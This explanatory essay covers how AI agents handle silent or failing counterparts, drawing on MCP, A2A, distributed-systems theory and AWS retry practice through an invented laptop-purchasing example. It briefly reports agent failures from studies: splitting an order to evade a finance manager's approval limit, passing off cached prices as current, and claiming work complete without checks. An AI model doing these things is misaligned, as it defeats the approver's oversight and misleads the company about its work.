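# How AI agents should behave when a counterpart they depend on disappears

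## Ways a counterpart disappears and what an agent can do about it

An AI agent is a language model, or another automated system, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Most of its actions depend on a counterpart, which is any tool, other agent or person whose response it needs to continue. Any counterpart can stop responding mid-task.

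### How an agent reaches tools, other agents and people

A language model by itself only produces text. Everything else it does goes through surrounding software that engineers call the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, maintains state and resumes work. In a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, such as a product number. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

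The model does not run between its turns, so it cannot detect time passing while it waits for a tool to respond. The harness tracks the time, and its settings determine whether the model ever receives a message that the call went unanswered.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for these exchanges. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. A company with a price database can put an MCP server in front of it, and any agent with an MCP client can then list the server's tools and call them. The main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

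Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, describes several kinds of reply. An ordinary result carries content. A tool execution error carries a message the model can act on, such as that a departure date must be in the future. A protocol error reports a problem with the request or the server, such as an unknown tool name. A server can also reply that it needs more input, which leaves the call unfinished until the client supplies a missing detail or a person's confirmation. Clients should show tool execution errors to the model but may withhold protocol errors, so two agents using the same broken tool may have different evidence about it.

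Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a separate standard for work that one agent delegates to another. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents send it tasks. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the delegating agent sees only a task number and the states the task passes through, not the partner's tools, memory or plan. A task can be submitted, in progress, or paused for input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

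People take part in an agent's work mostly by approving its actions. Anthropic's products let a user set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", or approve a whole plan before the agent starts. The general specification of the Model Context Protocol requires the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce this, so whoever builds the harness has to.

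### A purchasing agent with a 5 p.m. deadline

An invented example brings these parts together. A company asks its purchasing agent to buy 40 laptops. One supplier has offered a discount that lapses at 5 p.m. To take it, the agent needs three counterparts:

- a price tool, which returns current prices from several sellers, so that the agent can check that the offer is a good one;
- the supplier's own agent, which confirms stock and accepts the order;
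- a human approver, a finance manager who must agree to any purchase above $10,000.

At 4:30 one of them stops answering. The setting is close to real commerce. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal in which shopping and merchant agents handle pricing and orders over A2A, and a separate layer authorises payment.

### Four ways to classify a disappearance

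*Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it, where a user may be another system. It defines a service failure as a departure from correct service. In this sense, whether a counterpart has disappeared depends on what its user perceives, so the price tool may be running perfectly and still have disappeared for the purchasing agent.

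What the agent loses depends on which counterpart disappears. Without the price tool, it lacks information, which another catalogue might supply. Without the supplier's agent, it lacks the ability to act, because it has no other way to place this order. Without the finance manager, it lacks the authority to submit the order, even if it is technically able to. Losing one counterpart can cause more than one kind of loss. For example, the supplier's agent is also the only source on stock levels. An expired login to the price tool is a loss of authority, although it appears as a tool error.

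Disappearances can also be brief, recurring or permanent, and retrying helps only with some of them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a test bed with nine kinds of tool fault. Its timeouts, network errors and locked databases are transient, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six faults, including refused permissions, missing resources and truncated results, persist however often the agent retries.

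With those settings, suppose the price tool's fault is as likely to be persistent as transient. After *k* failed retries, the probability that it is persistent is 1/(1 + 0.5^*k*), which is two in three after one failure and eight in nine after three. These probabilities aren't known for real services, but each quick failure generally makes another quick attempt less likely to succeed. A longer pause may improve the chances by giving a repair time to finish. Recurring faults are harder to detect, because a price tool that works at 4:30, fails at 4:35 and works again at 4:40 looks healthy to an agent that remembers only the last call.

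An error message is easy to notice. Silence is harder, and a partial reply that looks complete is harder still. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) calls a failure loud if the agent has an error to read, as with a timeout error, a missing tool or a rejected input. In a quiet failure, the call succeeds and returns a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. A $900 laptop listed at $1,260 would be such a case.

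A tool can leave information out even when nothing has failed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools that connect agents to scientific databases, describes how limits on fields, filtering, pagination or coverage can make a valid response incomplete. If the price tool returns only the first page of sellers, the purchasing agent may conclude that the discount is the best price on the market. MCP's labels do not help here, because a result marked "complete" means only that the exchange is over, not that the list of prices is whole. A client can check the reply against a declared format, which catches a missing field or a word where a number should be, but not a wrong number. Agents sometimes build a false answer on such data and state it as fact, which is called fabrication.

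The last distinction is whether the agent loses other counterparts at the same time. If the price tool and the supplier's agent each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If they run in the same data centre and its outages cause all their failures, both are down together 1% of the time. Agents in different data centres can also fail together if they run on similar models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for such agents failing on the same inputs. A second supplier's agent may therefore be a poor backup if it runs on the same model as the first.

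### What the agent observes and what is true

Suppose the purchasing agent sends its order at 4:30 and has heard nothing by 4:40. The supplier's agent may have crashed, or it may be slow or overloaded with other buyers' orders. Its owner may also not want to honour the discount and see no reason to reply. If there is no limit on how late a reply can come, the purchasing agent can't be certain whether the supplier's agent is slow or has crashed, no matter how long it waits without a reply.

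A silent counterpart may also be working normally. Ghumare points out that, by default, an A2A request returns nothing until the task ends or pauses for input. A twenty-minute job looks like twenty minutes of silence, and network equipment between the two agents may cut the connection before the job ends. The caller can avoid this by asking for an immediate acknowledgement and then checking on the task, or by subscribing to updates.

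Even official software handles silence differently depending on the connection. When a client built on the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* probes a server on the same machine and gets no reply, it treats the server as an old version and tries the older handshake. Over the web, it reports a timeout instead. Both responses are sensible guesses about the usual cause of silence in that setting.

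A separate status check may not show whether the counterpart is working either. In *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) use the term "differential observability" for cases where a cloud system's own failure detectors miss a problem that others can see. For example, the supplier's status page can be green while no orders get through.

When an agent places an order rather than asks a question, the order may go through even though the reply is lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists this among four failure modes. If the purchasing agent simply sends the order again, the company may get 80 laptops. Checking the supplier's records first is safer but not foolproof, because a recent order can take time to appear there. An action with several parts may also have been only partly completed, with the laptops reserved but the discount not applied.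 Or another buyer may have taken the stock since the agent last looked, in which case the error is real and the same order will keep failing. Resending an order won't create a duplicate if the order is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Suppliers can arrange this by giving each order a unique number and ignoring repeats.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of believing a counterpart has disappeared when it hasn't. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists the false belief that a tool is unavailable as one type of agent error. The agent then drops the subtask or asks the user for help it does not need.

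### Six responses and their costs

| Response | In the purchasing example | Main cost | Case it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Leave the order with the supplier's agent until 4:45 | Time that the other responses may need | A counterpart that is probably busy, with the deadline some way off |
| Retry | Query the price tool again after 2 seconds, then 4, then 8 | More load on a struggling service; duplicate orders | Brief faults and idempotent requests |
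| Substitute | Use a second price catalogue, or another supplier | A worse or less trusted result; the spare may share the fault | Lost information or ability to act, where an independent alternative exists |
| Deliver part | Send the finance manager a price comparison with the gaps marked | Someone else must finish, and may overlook the gaps | Work that is useful in pieces |
| Hand back | Report at 4:35 that the supplier's agent is silent, and ask what to do | A person's time and attention | Lost authority, or a choice that turns on someone's preferences |
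| Stop in a safe state | Release any reserved stock, record each step and end the task | The company misses the discount | Cases where going on risks harm that is hard to undo |

Lengthening the pauses between retries, as in the second row, is called backoff. A safe state is one in which stopping does the least harm, and an agent may have to do more work to reach it. For example, an agent that stops after reserving the laptops but before paying for them ties up stock and may incur a cancellation fee.

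Each response has a faulty version that resembles it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents recognise when not to act, names several. In "silent tool substitution", the agent uses the wrong tool and presents the result as if it were correct. The purchasing agent would be doing this if it took last month's prices from a cached page and called them current. "No retry on failure" means treating a single not-found result as final. In "partial abstention", the agent catches some problems in a request but carries out other parts that it should also have left alone. "Constraint circumvention", in which the agent works around a required gate, is the most relevant to a missing approver. For example, the agent could split the order into four purchases of $9,000 to get it past the finance manager's limit, which might look like resourcefulness in the log.

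### Why no response is best everywhere

At 4:40, the purchasing agent can't tell whether the supplier's agent is overloaded and will reply at 4:50 or has crashed until morning. Any fixed rule makes the purchasing agent do the same thing in both cases, so it will either lose the laptops by waiting for an agent that has crashed or pay too much by switching suppliers when the reply was ten minutes away.

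The right response depends on the stakes as well as the odds that the counterpart will return. Suppose a second supplier will take the order for $2,000 more, but only until 4:45. Let *p* be the probability that the first supplier returns in time, and *C* the cost to the company of having no laptops. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is cheaper than switching only if *p* > 1 − 2,000/*C*. If the laptops are for staff who start on Monday and *C* is $10,000, *p* must exceed 0.8, but if they are spares and *C* is $2,500, it need only exceed 0.2. An agent that puts *p* at 0.5 should therefore switch in the first case and wait in the second, even though the supplier's silence is the same in both.

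This calculation does not apply when the missing counterpart is the finance manager. The company reserved the approval decision for a person, and an agent that weighs the harm of skipping approval against the harm of delay is already making that decision itself.

Handing a problem back also has limits. If the finance manager needs twenty minutes to look at it, the agent has to raise it by 4:40, well before it has run out of other things to try. Asking about everything doesn't solve this. Anthropic observes that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always pushes on risks misreading what the user wanted.

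### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs about distributed systems, which are sets of computers that coordinate by exchanging messages, can rule out whole families of waiting rules if their assumptions hold. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams of language-model agents share the basic properties of such systems: members work from local information, run at the same time, communicate by messages and can fail. It also concedes that the match is loose in places. Agents write to each other in natural language, which can be misread, and their failures can be failures of meaning. Theorems about crashed machines therefore do not cover an agent that replies promptly with nonsense.

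Engineering practice and outage reports show which rules have survived heavy use and how others failed. But companies usually write these reports about themselves, after something has gone badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Studies of firms that lost a supplier can estimate the cost of substitution and the losses that spread from one firm to the next, but the delays in these cases run to weeks or months, and people did the improvising. Robotaxi incidents show what "stop in a safe state" means for an automated system in the middle of a street, though there are few to learn from.

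Only controlled experiments on language-model agents isolate the cause, by running the same task with and without a fault and comparing the answers with a known truth. But researchers choose the faults themselves, and the models they test are soon out of date. Written rules for when a supervisor is absent record what institutions decided a subordinate may do alone, but a rule can stay in force for decades without anyone testing it. Attempts to train agents show whether their behaviour can change, at least on tests that resemble the training.

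Reid and colleagues recommend checking whether several methods agree, and testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to harm. The purchasing agent might start with simulated suppliers that disappear at planned points, then work with real quotes without the power to order, and only then place small orders that the company could afford to get wrong.

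## What theory proves about waiting for a silent partner

At 4:30 the purchasing agent sends its order for 40 laptops and gets no reply. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, usually as two machines joined by a network that may lose their messages. They have proved that some guarantees are impossible under any waiting rule. Within those limits, basic probability and arithmetic are enough to choose a sensible rule.

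### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped apart, with the enemy between them. They will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, so neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, follow a night on which every trip succeeds:

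1. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A can't commit himself yet.
2. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now B is the one in doubt. He knows that A will not attack without the acknowledgement, and he can't tell whether A has it.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement, which puts A in doubt again, and so on.

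The proof that this never ends is by induction on the number of messages delivered. With no messages, B never hears of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now assume that *k* messages are not enough, and suppose that *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if it didn't arrive. The last message therefore made no difference and *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

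The generals need common knowledge, which means that A knows the plan, B knows that A knows it, A knows that B knows that, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one of these levels.

The purchasing agent is in the same position if the company will pay only when certain that the supplier has set the laptops aside, and the supplier will set them aside only when certain of payment. Further confirmations can't help, so one side has to accept some risk. If the company commits to paying for whatever the supplier ships against this order, the order only has to arrive once. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, sending three copies leaves a one in a thousand chance that the supplier receives none. Putting the same unique order number on each copy keeps the supplier from treating them as three orders.

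### One possible crash rules out guaranteed agreement

The generals fail because messages can go missing. A theorem from 1985 shows that perfect delivery would not be enough if one participant might crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, consider two or more processes (running programs) that have to agree on a value, 0 or 1. Each starts with its own input of 0 or 1, and a process that has decided can't change its decision. Their protocol has to meet three requirements:

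- No two processes ever decide on different values.
- Both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes, which excludes the trivial protocol of always choosing 0.
- In every run with at most one crash, in which all messages to working processes eventually arrive, some process eventually decides.

The theorem is that no protocol meets all three. It assumes no limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a process may run. The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts, and they have no other way to detect a crash. They are deterministic, so the same state and the same incoming message always lead to the same next step. The network still delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

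The proof follows undecided states of the whole system, from which either outcome, 0 or 1, could follow depending on the order of events. At least one starting state must be undecided. If none were, one could line up the starting states so that neighbours differ in only one process's input, and somewhere a state bound to end in 0 would sit next to one bound to end in 1. If the process whose input differs crashes before it does anything, the others can run identically from both states and reach the same decision, which contradicts the two states having different outcomes.

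The harder step shows that, from any undecided state, the system can deliver any given waiting message and still be undecided, if it delivers certain other messages first. Otherwise, at some point a single step by one process would settle the outcome, and that process might crash before taking it. The others would then have to decide without it, even though its next step could still lead to either result if it were only slow. So the system can keep delivering the oldest waiting message in this way, with others before it when needed, and never decide.

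That requires an endless run of unlucky timing. Fischer and colleagues say their result does not make agreement impossible in practice, but shows the need for more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also give a protocol that always works if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none crashes later, even if nobody knows which ones are dead. Counterparts that are missing from the start are easier to handle than one that disappears halfway. This is a reason for the purchasing agent to check that the supplier's agent and the finance manager are both responding before it commits to anything.

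A single agent can still give up under the theorem. The purchasing agent has a clock and can abandon the order at 4:45 whatever happens, but it can't guarantee that the supplier's agent will also treat the order as abandoned. The theorem still applies even though language models choose their words partly at random, because that randomness is not carefully designed to produce agreement, as it is in randomised agreement protocols.

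### Failure detectors that make mistakes

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) proposed a way around the theorem. It gives each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it currently suspects have crashed. The list may be wrong, may change, and may differ between processes.

Completeness limits the crashes that a detector misses. Strong completeness means that every working process eventually and permanently suspects every crashed process. Weak completeness requires only that each crashed process is eventually and permanently suspected by at least one working process. Accuracy limits false alarms. Strong accuracy means that no process is suspected before it crashes, while weak accuracy requires only that some working process is never suspected. Either form of accuracy can also be "eventual", meaning it must hold only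 from some point onwards. A detector needs both completeness and accuracy, because one that always suspects every process is complete but gives no information about which processes have crashed.

Processes can reach agreement using a failure detector with only weak completeness and eventual weak accuracy, as long as a majority of them keep working. The detector may keep making mistakes forever, provided that from some point on every working process trusts one particular working process. In practice, that trust only has to last long enough for them to decide.

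Chandra and Toueg outline how to build a failure detector from timeouts. Every process regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If a process hears nothing from another for the length of its timeout, it adds that process to its list of suspects. If a message later arrives, it takes that process off the list and lengthens the timeout for it. This can't work when message delays have no limit, because it would then let the processes solve the problem that Fischer and colleagues proved unsolvable. It does work in many real systems, where the timeout eventually grows long enough.

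When the detector performs badly, the processes may never reach a decision, but they still never reach conflicting ones. A false suspicion causes delay but no other damage. The purchasing agent can aim for the same property. If it suspects at 4:36 that the supplier's agent has crashed, it can ask a second supplier for a quote, which does no harm if the first supplier replies at 4:37. If it placed a second order instead, the company could end up with 80 laptops.

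### Estimating whether a silent counterpart is dead

Choosing a timeout means deciding how much suspicion is enough. Let *q* be the prior probability that the counterpart is dead, meaning that it will never reply. Suppose that a live counterpart replies after an exponentially distributed delay of rate *r*, so that its mean reply time is 1/*r* and the probability that it is still silent after *t* minutes is exp(−*rt*). A dead counterpart is certain to be silent. Bayes' rule then gives

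P(dead after *t* minutes of silence) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) exp(−*rt*)).

If *q* = 0.05 and the mean reply time is 2 minutes, a live counterpart has a 13.5% chance of still being silent after 4 minutes. The probability that the counterpart is dead is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.135), or about 28%. After 10 minutes it is 89%. The odds of death double every 1.4 minutes and become even just before the 6-minute mark.

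The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show:

| Assumption | 2 min | 4 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.05, mean reply time 2 minutes | 13% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Same, but *q* = 0.01 | 3% | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| *q* = 0.05, but one live counterpart in ten has a mean reply time of 30 minutes | 11% | 20% | 40% | 51% |
| *q* = 0.05, but the network loses 5% of replies for good | 12% | 23% | 48% | 51% |

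If the counterpart is more reliable, the agent takes only a few minutes longer to conclude that it is dead. A minority of slow jobs matters much more, and an agent that estimates reply times from quick, routine requests will miss it. If replies can be lost, the probability that the counterpart is dead never rises above 51%, because a live counterpart whose reply was lost stays silent as long as a dead one. More waiting is then useless, and the agent needs other evidence, such as the order's status.

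A supplier's silence can also change whether the agent should switch to another one. In the earlier example, a second supplier would take the order for $2,000 more until 4:45, and the decision depended on *p*, the probability that the first supplier would return in time. On the assumptions in the first row of the table, *p* falls from about 0.95 at 4:30 to 0.01 at 4:45 if the silence continues. If waiting itself costs nothing, the agent should wait until just before 4:45, because the price of switching stays the same while the agent learns more about whether the first supplier will return. If that supplier is still silent then, the agent should switch even if the laptops are only spares worth $2,500 to the company, because continuing to wait has an expected cost of about $2,475, compared with $2,000 for switching.

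### Choosing a timeout when waiting costs money

Waiting is rarely free, and the agent may not know how likely a reply is. Mathematicians call this the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days she will ski can rent skis each day or buy a pair, and she wants to avoid spending much more than she would have if she had known. Waiting is like renting, and switching supplier is like buying. If waiting costs $2 a minute and switching costs $60 at any time, the rule is to wait for 30 minutes, when the agent has spent as much on waiting as switching would cost, and then switch if no reply has come.

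This strategy never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. Let *T* be the number of minutes until the reply arrives, with *T* infinite if it never comes. Someone who knew *T* would either wait for the reply or switch at once, whichever was cheaper, and would pay the smaller of 2*T* and 60 dollars.

- If *T* is at most 30, the agent receives the reply and pays 2*T*, which is also the best possible cost.
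- If *T* is more than 30, the agent pays $60 for waiting and $60 for switching. The best choice was to switch at once for $60, so the agent pays exactly twice as much.

No fixed timeout other than 30 minutes has as good a guarantee. Suppose an agent switches after *s* minutes and the reply would have come a moment later. The agent pays 2*s* + 60. If *s* is below 30, waiting for the reply would have cost about 2*s*, so the agent pays about 1 + 30/*s* times the best cost. If *s* is above 30, switching immediately would have cost 60, so the agent pays (2*s* + 60)/60 times the best cost. Both ratios are greater than 2. Drawing the timeout at random does better on average. If the probability density is proportional to exp(*s*/30) between 0 and 30 minutes, the expected cost is at most about 1.58 times the best.

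The 30-minute rule uses no information about the counterpart, and an agent that has such information can save money. With *q* = 0.05 and a mean reply time of 2 minutes, as before, waiting another minute costs $2 and a reply would save $60, so waiting is worthwhile only while the probability that the counterpart is dead is below 14/15. The agent reaches that point after about 11 minutes. If it switches then, it pays an average of $8.12 per order, compared with $9.80 under the 30-minute rule. But if those figures are wrong and the reply would have come just after the switch, the agent pays 3.7 times the best cost. I expect the estimate to be worth using for a supplier with hundreds of past orders, and the 30-minute rule's guarantee to be safer for a new one.

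The rule also assumes that switching stays available at the same price. A thirty-minute wait from 4:30 would end at 5:00, but the second supplier stops taking the order at 4:45, so the purchasing agent has to switch by then.

### Deadlock, when nobody has crashed

A silent counterpart may be dead or slow, but it may also be waiting, directly or through others, for the agent that is waiting for it. In this state, called deadlock, each party waits for another in a circle, so none can proceed.

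Suppose the purchasing agent has locked the department's budget and will keep it locked until it gets the laptops. The supplier's agent has locked the laptops and is waiting for a delivery slot. The courier's agent has taken the only slot and is waiting to lock the same budget, from which the department pays for deliveries. All three agents are running normally, but none will ever finish.

In 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, set out four conditions that must all hold for this to happen. Removing any one of them is enough:

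| Condition | In the example | A way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one agent at a time can use the budget, the laptops or the slot | Let several agents draw separate amounts from the budget, so that the courier's agent gets its fee and finishes |
| Hold and wait | Each agent keeps what it has while it waits for more | Make each agent request everything at once and hold nothing until all of it is free |
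| No preemption | Nobody can take a resource from the agent that holds it | Make the courier's agent give up the slot when it can't have the budget, and request both again later |
| Circular wait | The budget's holder wants the laptops, the laptops' holder wants the slot, and the slot's holder wants the budget | Make every agent acquire resources in the order budget, laptops, slot, so that the courier's agent can't hold the slot while it waits for the budget |

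Each remedy has drawbacks. Coffman and colleagues point out that requesting everything at once can leave resources unused for long periods, and that giving a resource up is convenient only if its state is easy to save and restore. Mutual exclusion is sometimes unavoidable, since a supplier can't sell the same 40 laptops twice. Requesting resources in a fixed order takes little effort inside one system, but agents from three companies would first have to agree on the order.

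The alternative is to let deadlocks happen and then detect them. With one resource of each kind, a program can draw an arrow from each resource to the one its holder is requesting. A closed loop of arrows means deadlock, and the program can abort tasks until the loop breaks. But this requires information about all the arrows, and the purchasing agent can tell only that the supplier's agent is silent. After 20 minutes, the silence formula would give a 99.9% probability that the supplier's agent is dead, even though that agent is working perfectly.

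A timeout can still end the deadlock without anyone diagnosing it, if the agent releases what it holds when it gives up. An agent that switches to another supplier but keeps the budget locked solves its own problem and leaves the other two stuck.

### Why a participant in two-phase commit can get stuck

Sometimes several parties must all act or all refrain. The company wants the supplier to sell, the payment system to pay and the courier to deliver, or else none of these. The classic protocol for this is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe in these steps:

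1. A coordinator asks every participant to prepare.
2. A participant that can do its part records this permanently and replies that it is prepared. One that can't do its part aborts.
3. If every participant is prepared, the coordinator decides to commit and tells them all. If a reply takes too long, it tells them all to abort.

A participant can withdraw freely until it replies that it is prepared. After that, its vote is binding, as *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) explains. Suppose the coordinator disappears just after the last vote. The supplier's agent can't safely abort, because the coordinator may have told the payment system to commit, and the payment may already have gone through. It can't safely commit either, because the coordinator may have given up waiting for a late reply and told the courier to abort. The supplier's agent has to keep the laptops reserved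 until the coordinator recovers. Asking the other participants helps if one of them has heard the decision, but not if they are all in the same position.

Better engineering can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Fischer and colleagues note that their theorem implies that every asynchronous commit protocol has a "window of vulnerability", in which one slow or missing process can make all the others wait indefinitely. Gray and Lamport's protocol, Paxos Commit, reduces the danger by using 2*F* + 1 coordinators. It makes progress if at least *F* + 1 are working, so a system with three coordinators can survive the loss of one. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case *F* = 0, with a single coordinator. Paxos Commit needs more messages, and its progress still depends on them arriving reasonably promptly.

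Appointing a new coordinator is not enough, because the old one may only have been slow. Participants could then receive conflicting instructions from both.

### Leases and fencing tokens

The same danger arises whenever an agent wrongly assumes a counterpart has failed and replaces it. Chandra and Toueg describe a blunt solution from the Isis system, which forced any wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. A company can do that to its own software, but it can't shut down a supplier's agent.

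Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't change the file without that computer's approval. If the server can't reach the computer, it waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change, without needing to find out whether the computer has crashed. The holder has to stop relying on the lease slightly before it ends by the server's clock, to allow for the time the lease took to arrive and for differences between the clocks.

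Short leases free resources sooner after a crash, while long ones need fewer renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep unshared files consistent by 90% compared with using no leases. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. The supplier's agent could hold the laptops for a few minutes at a time and let the purchasing agent renew the hold. If the purchasing agent crashed, the hold would expire and the laptops would go back on sale. A prepared vote in two-phase commit can't expire this way, because one participant might commit just before the expiry and another withdraw just after it.

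A lease works only if its holder notices when it expires. This is a weak point for language models because they do not run between turns. Suppose the company gives worker agent A a ten-minute lease to place the order. A calls a slow tool and resumes 15 minutes later, still planning to place the order. By then, the company has given the job to worker B.

A fencing token deals with this at the receiving end. It is a number that goes up each time someone new gets the job, so A might have token 7 and B token 8. The supplier's system records the highest token it has received and rejects any order with a lower one. Once it has received B's token, it rejects A's late order, even if A believes its lease is still valid.

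The tokens still allow a duplicate order if A's order arrives before B's. The supplier's system has received no token higher than 7, so it accepts A's order and then B's. The Paxos algorithm, on which Gray and Lamport build, uses ballot numbers, which work like fencing tokens, to prevent a similar problem. A new leader first sends its number to the machines that record decisions. They stop accepting lower numbers and report what they have already accepted. If a value may already have been chosen, the new leader has to continue with that value. B should likewise present token 8 and ask about existing orders before it places one. All of this depends on the supplier's system checking the tokens.

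### How far the theory applies to language models

These results assume that programs follow their protocol exactly until they stop. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested how well ideas from distributed systems apply to teams of language-model agents. They gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks, such as writing functions for a mathematics library. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Software assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment, and the agents claimed their own in the other.

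Teams with assigned subtasks had a median speedup of 1.36 over a single agent, and they gained most when more of the work could run in parallel, as theory predicts. Teams that organised themselves had a median of 0.88, so they were slower than one agent working alone. They also had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4. But they coped better with slow members, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work. The slowest agent in a round lagged by a median of 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 with fixed assignments.

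Those delays lasted seconds, and the agents did reply. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not remove an agent in their experiments, and they leave tolerance of unresponsive agents to future work. In one run, which shows what can happen without a timeout, an agent in a team of four sent the same message 13 rounds in a row, saying it was still blocked on one subtask and standing by. The researchers also repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds, and excluded those that kept failing. The self-organised teams needed 91 such retries, 60 of them with GPT-5.2. Repeating and excluding runs is reasonable in a study of speed, but it removes many of the runs that could have shown how a team gets stuck.

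The comparison is weakest on how participants fail. In Gray and Lamport's model, a failed process "does not perform incorrect actions and does not forget its state", but a language-model agent can act incorrectly and forget. The supplier's agent may promise to hold the laptops and then lose the promise when its harness shortens the conversation to save space. Ordinary software has to record and enforce the promise for the agent's vote to be binding.

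Plausible but wrong replies are a bigger problem. If the supplier's agent promptly confirmed an order it had never placed, a failure detector would still report that the agent was healthy. In the programming experiments, agents reported when their own subtasks were complete, and the system let others build on the work without checking that the tests had passed. In another run, three Gemini agents claimed the same subtask in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. No message was late or lost, so a timeout would not have caught the conflict.

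Distributed-systems theory calls it a Byzantine failure when a process sends false or arbitrary messages. The usual defence is to ask several processes and accept the majority answer. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time. As with backup suppliers, agents that run on the same model give less protection. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, which is easy for prices and hard for two differently worded summaries of a contract. For a single confirmation, the purchasing agent does better to look up the order number in the supplier's records, which tests the claim itself.

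## How software engineers handle dependencies that stop answering

A program that builds a web page usually calls several other programs, for prices, payments or stock levels. Engineers call these its dependencies, and they have long had to plan for what happens when one stops responding. Much of the practical advice comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Most of the methods are simple, but some that help one caller can harm a service that thousands of callers share.

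### Timeouts based on measured response times

A program that is waiting for a reply holds memory and network connections. If enough calls wait at once, the program runs out of these resources and can't serve anyone, including users whose requests have nothing to do with the unresponsive dependency. A timeout limits how long each call can hold these resources.

AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends basing the timeout on measured response times. The engineer decides what share of healthy calls may time out by mistake, for example 0.1%, and sets the timeout to the response time that the other 99.9% stay within. If 999 out of 1,000 price queries return within 3 seconds, the timeout is 3 seconds.

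This works badly when nearly all replies take about the same time, because a slight slowdown then pushes most calls past the limit. Engineers add some padding to the limit to prevent this. The timer may also cover more work than they realise. One system at Amazon had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, and a few of its calls timed out after each software update. The timer included setting up a new secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds. The team fixed this by opening connections before any traffic arrived.

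An agent needs a separate timeout for each counterpart, since a price query may take a second and a supplier's agent may take twenty minutes to reply. AWS's guidance on running agents likewise recommends separate timeout and retry settings for each tool (*AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*).

### Retries and how they multiply

Many failures are brief, so retrying often works. But AWS calls retries "selfish", because the caller improves its own chances by taking up more of the server's time. The extra load is small when failures are rare, but if a dependency is failing because it is overloaded, retries make the problem worse.

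Retries also multiply when several layers of a system each make them. AWS describes a request that passes through five layers of services, the last of which queries a database. If the database starts to fail and each layer makes three attempts, the database receives 3^5 = 243 queries for one customer request. If each layer instead makes three retries after its first attempt, the database receives 4^5 = 1,024.

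Agents add their own layers of retries. Suppose the model calls the price tool up to three times, the harness tries each call up to three times, and the network library inside the harness tries each of those attempts up to three times. One price check can then reach the tool 27 times. If the tool passes each query to a database through three similar layers, the database could receive 729 queries.

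AWS usually retries at only one layer. For an agent, the harness is a good choice, because each retry by the model uses another model turn. The harness can make a few quick attempts and, if they all fail, report the failure and the number of attempts to the model.

Retrying can't fix a permanent error, such as an invalid product number, but AWS warns that some errors that seem permanent go away once new data has spread through the system.

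### Backoff, jitter and retry limits

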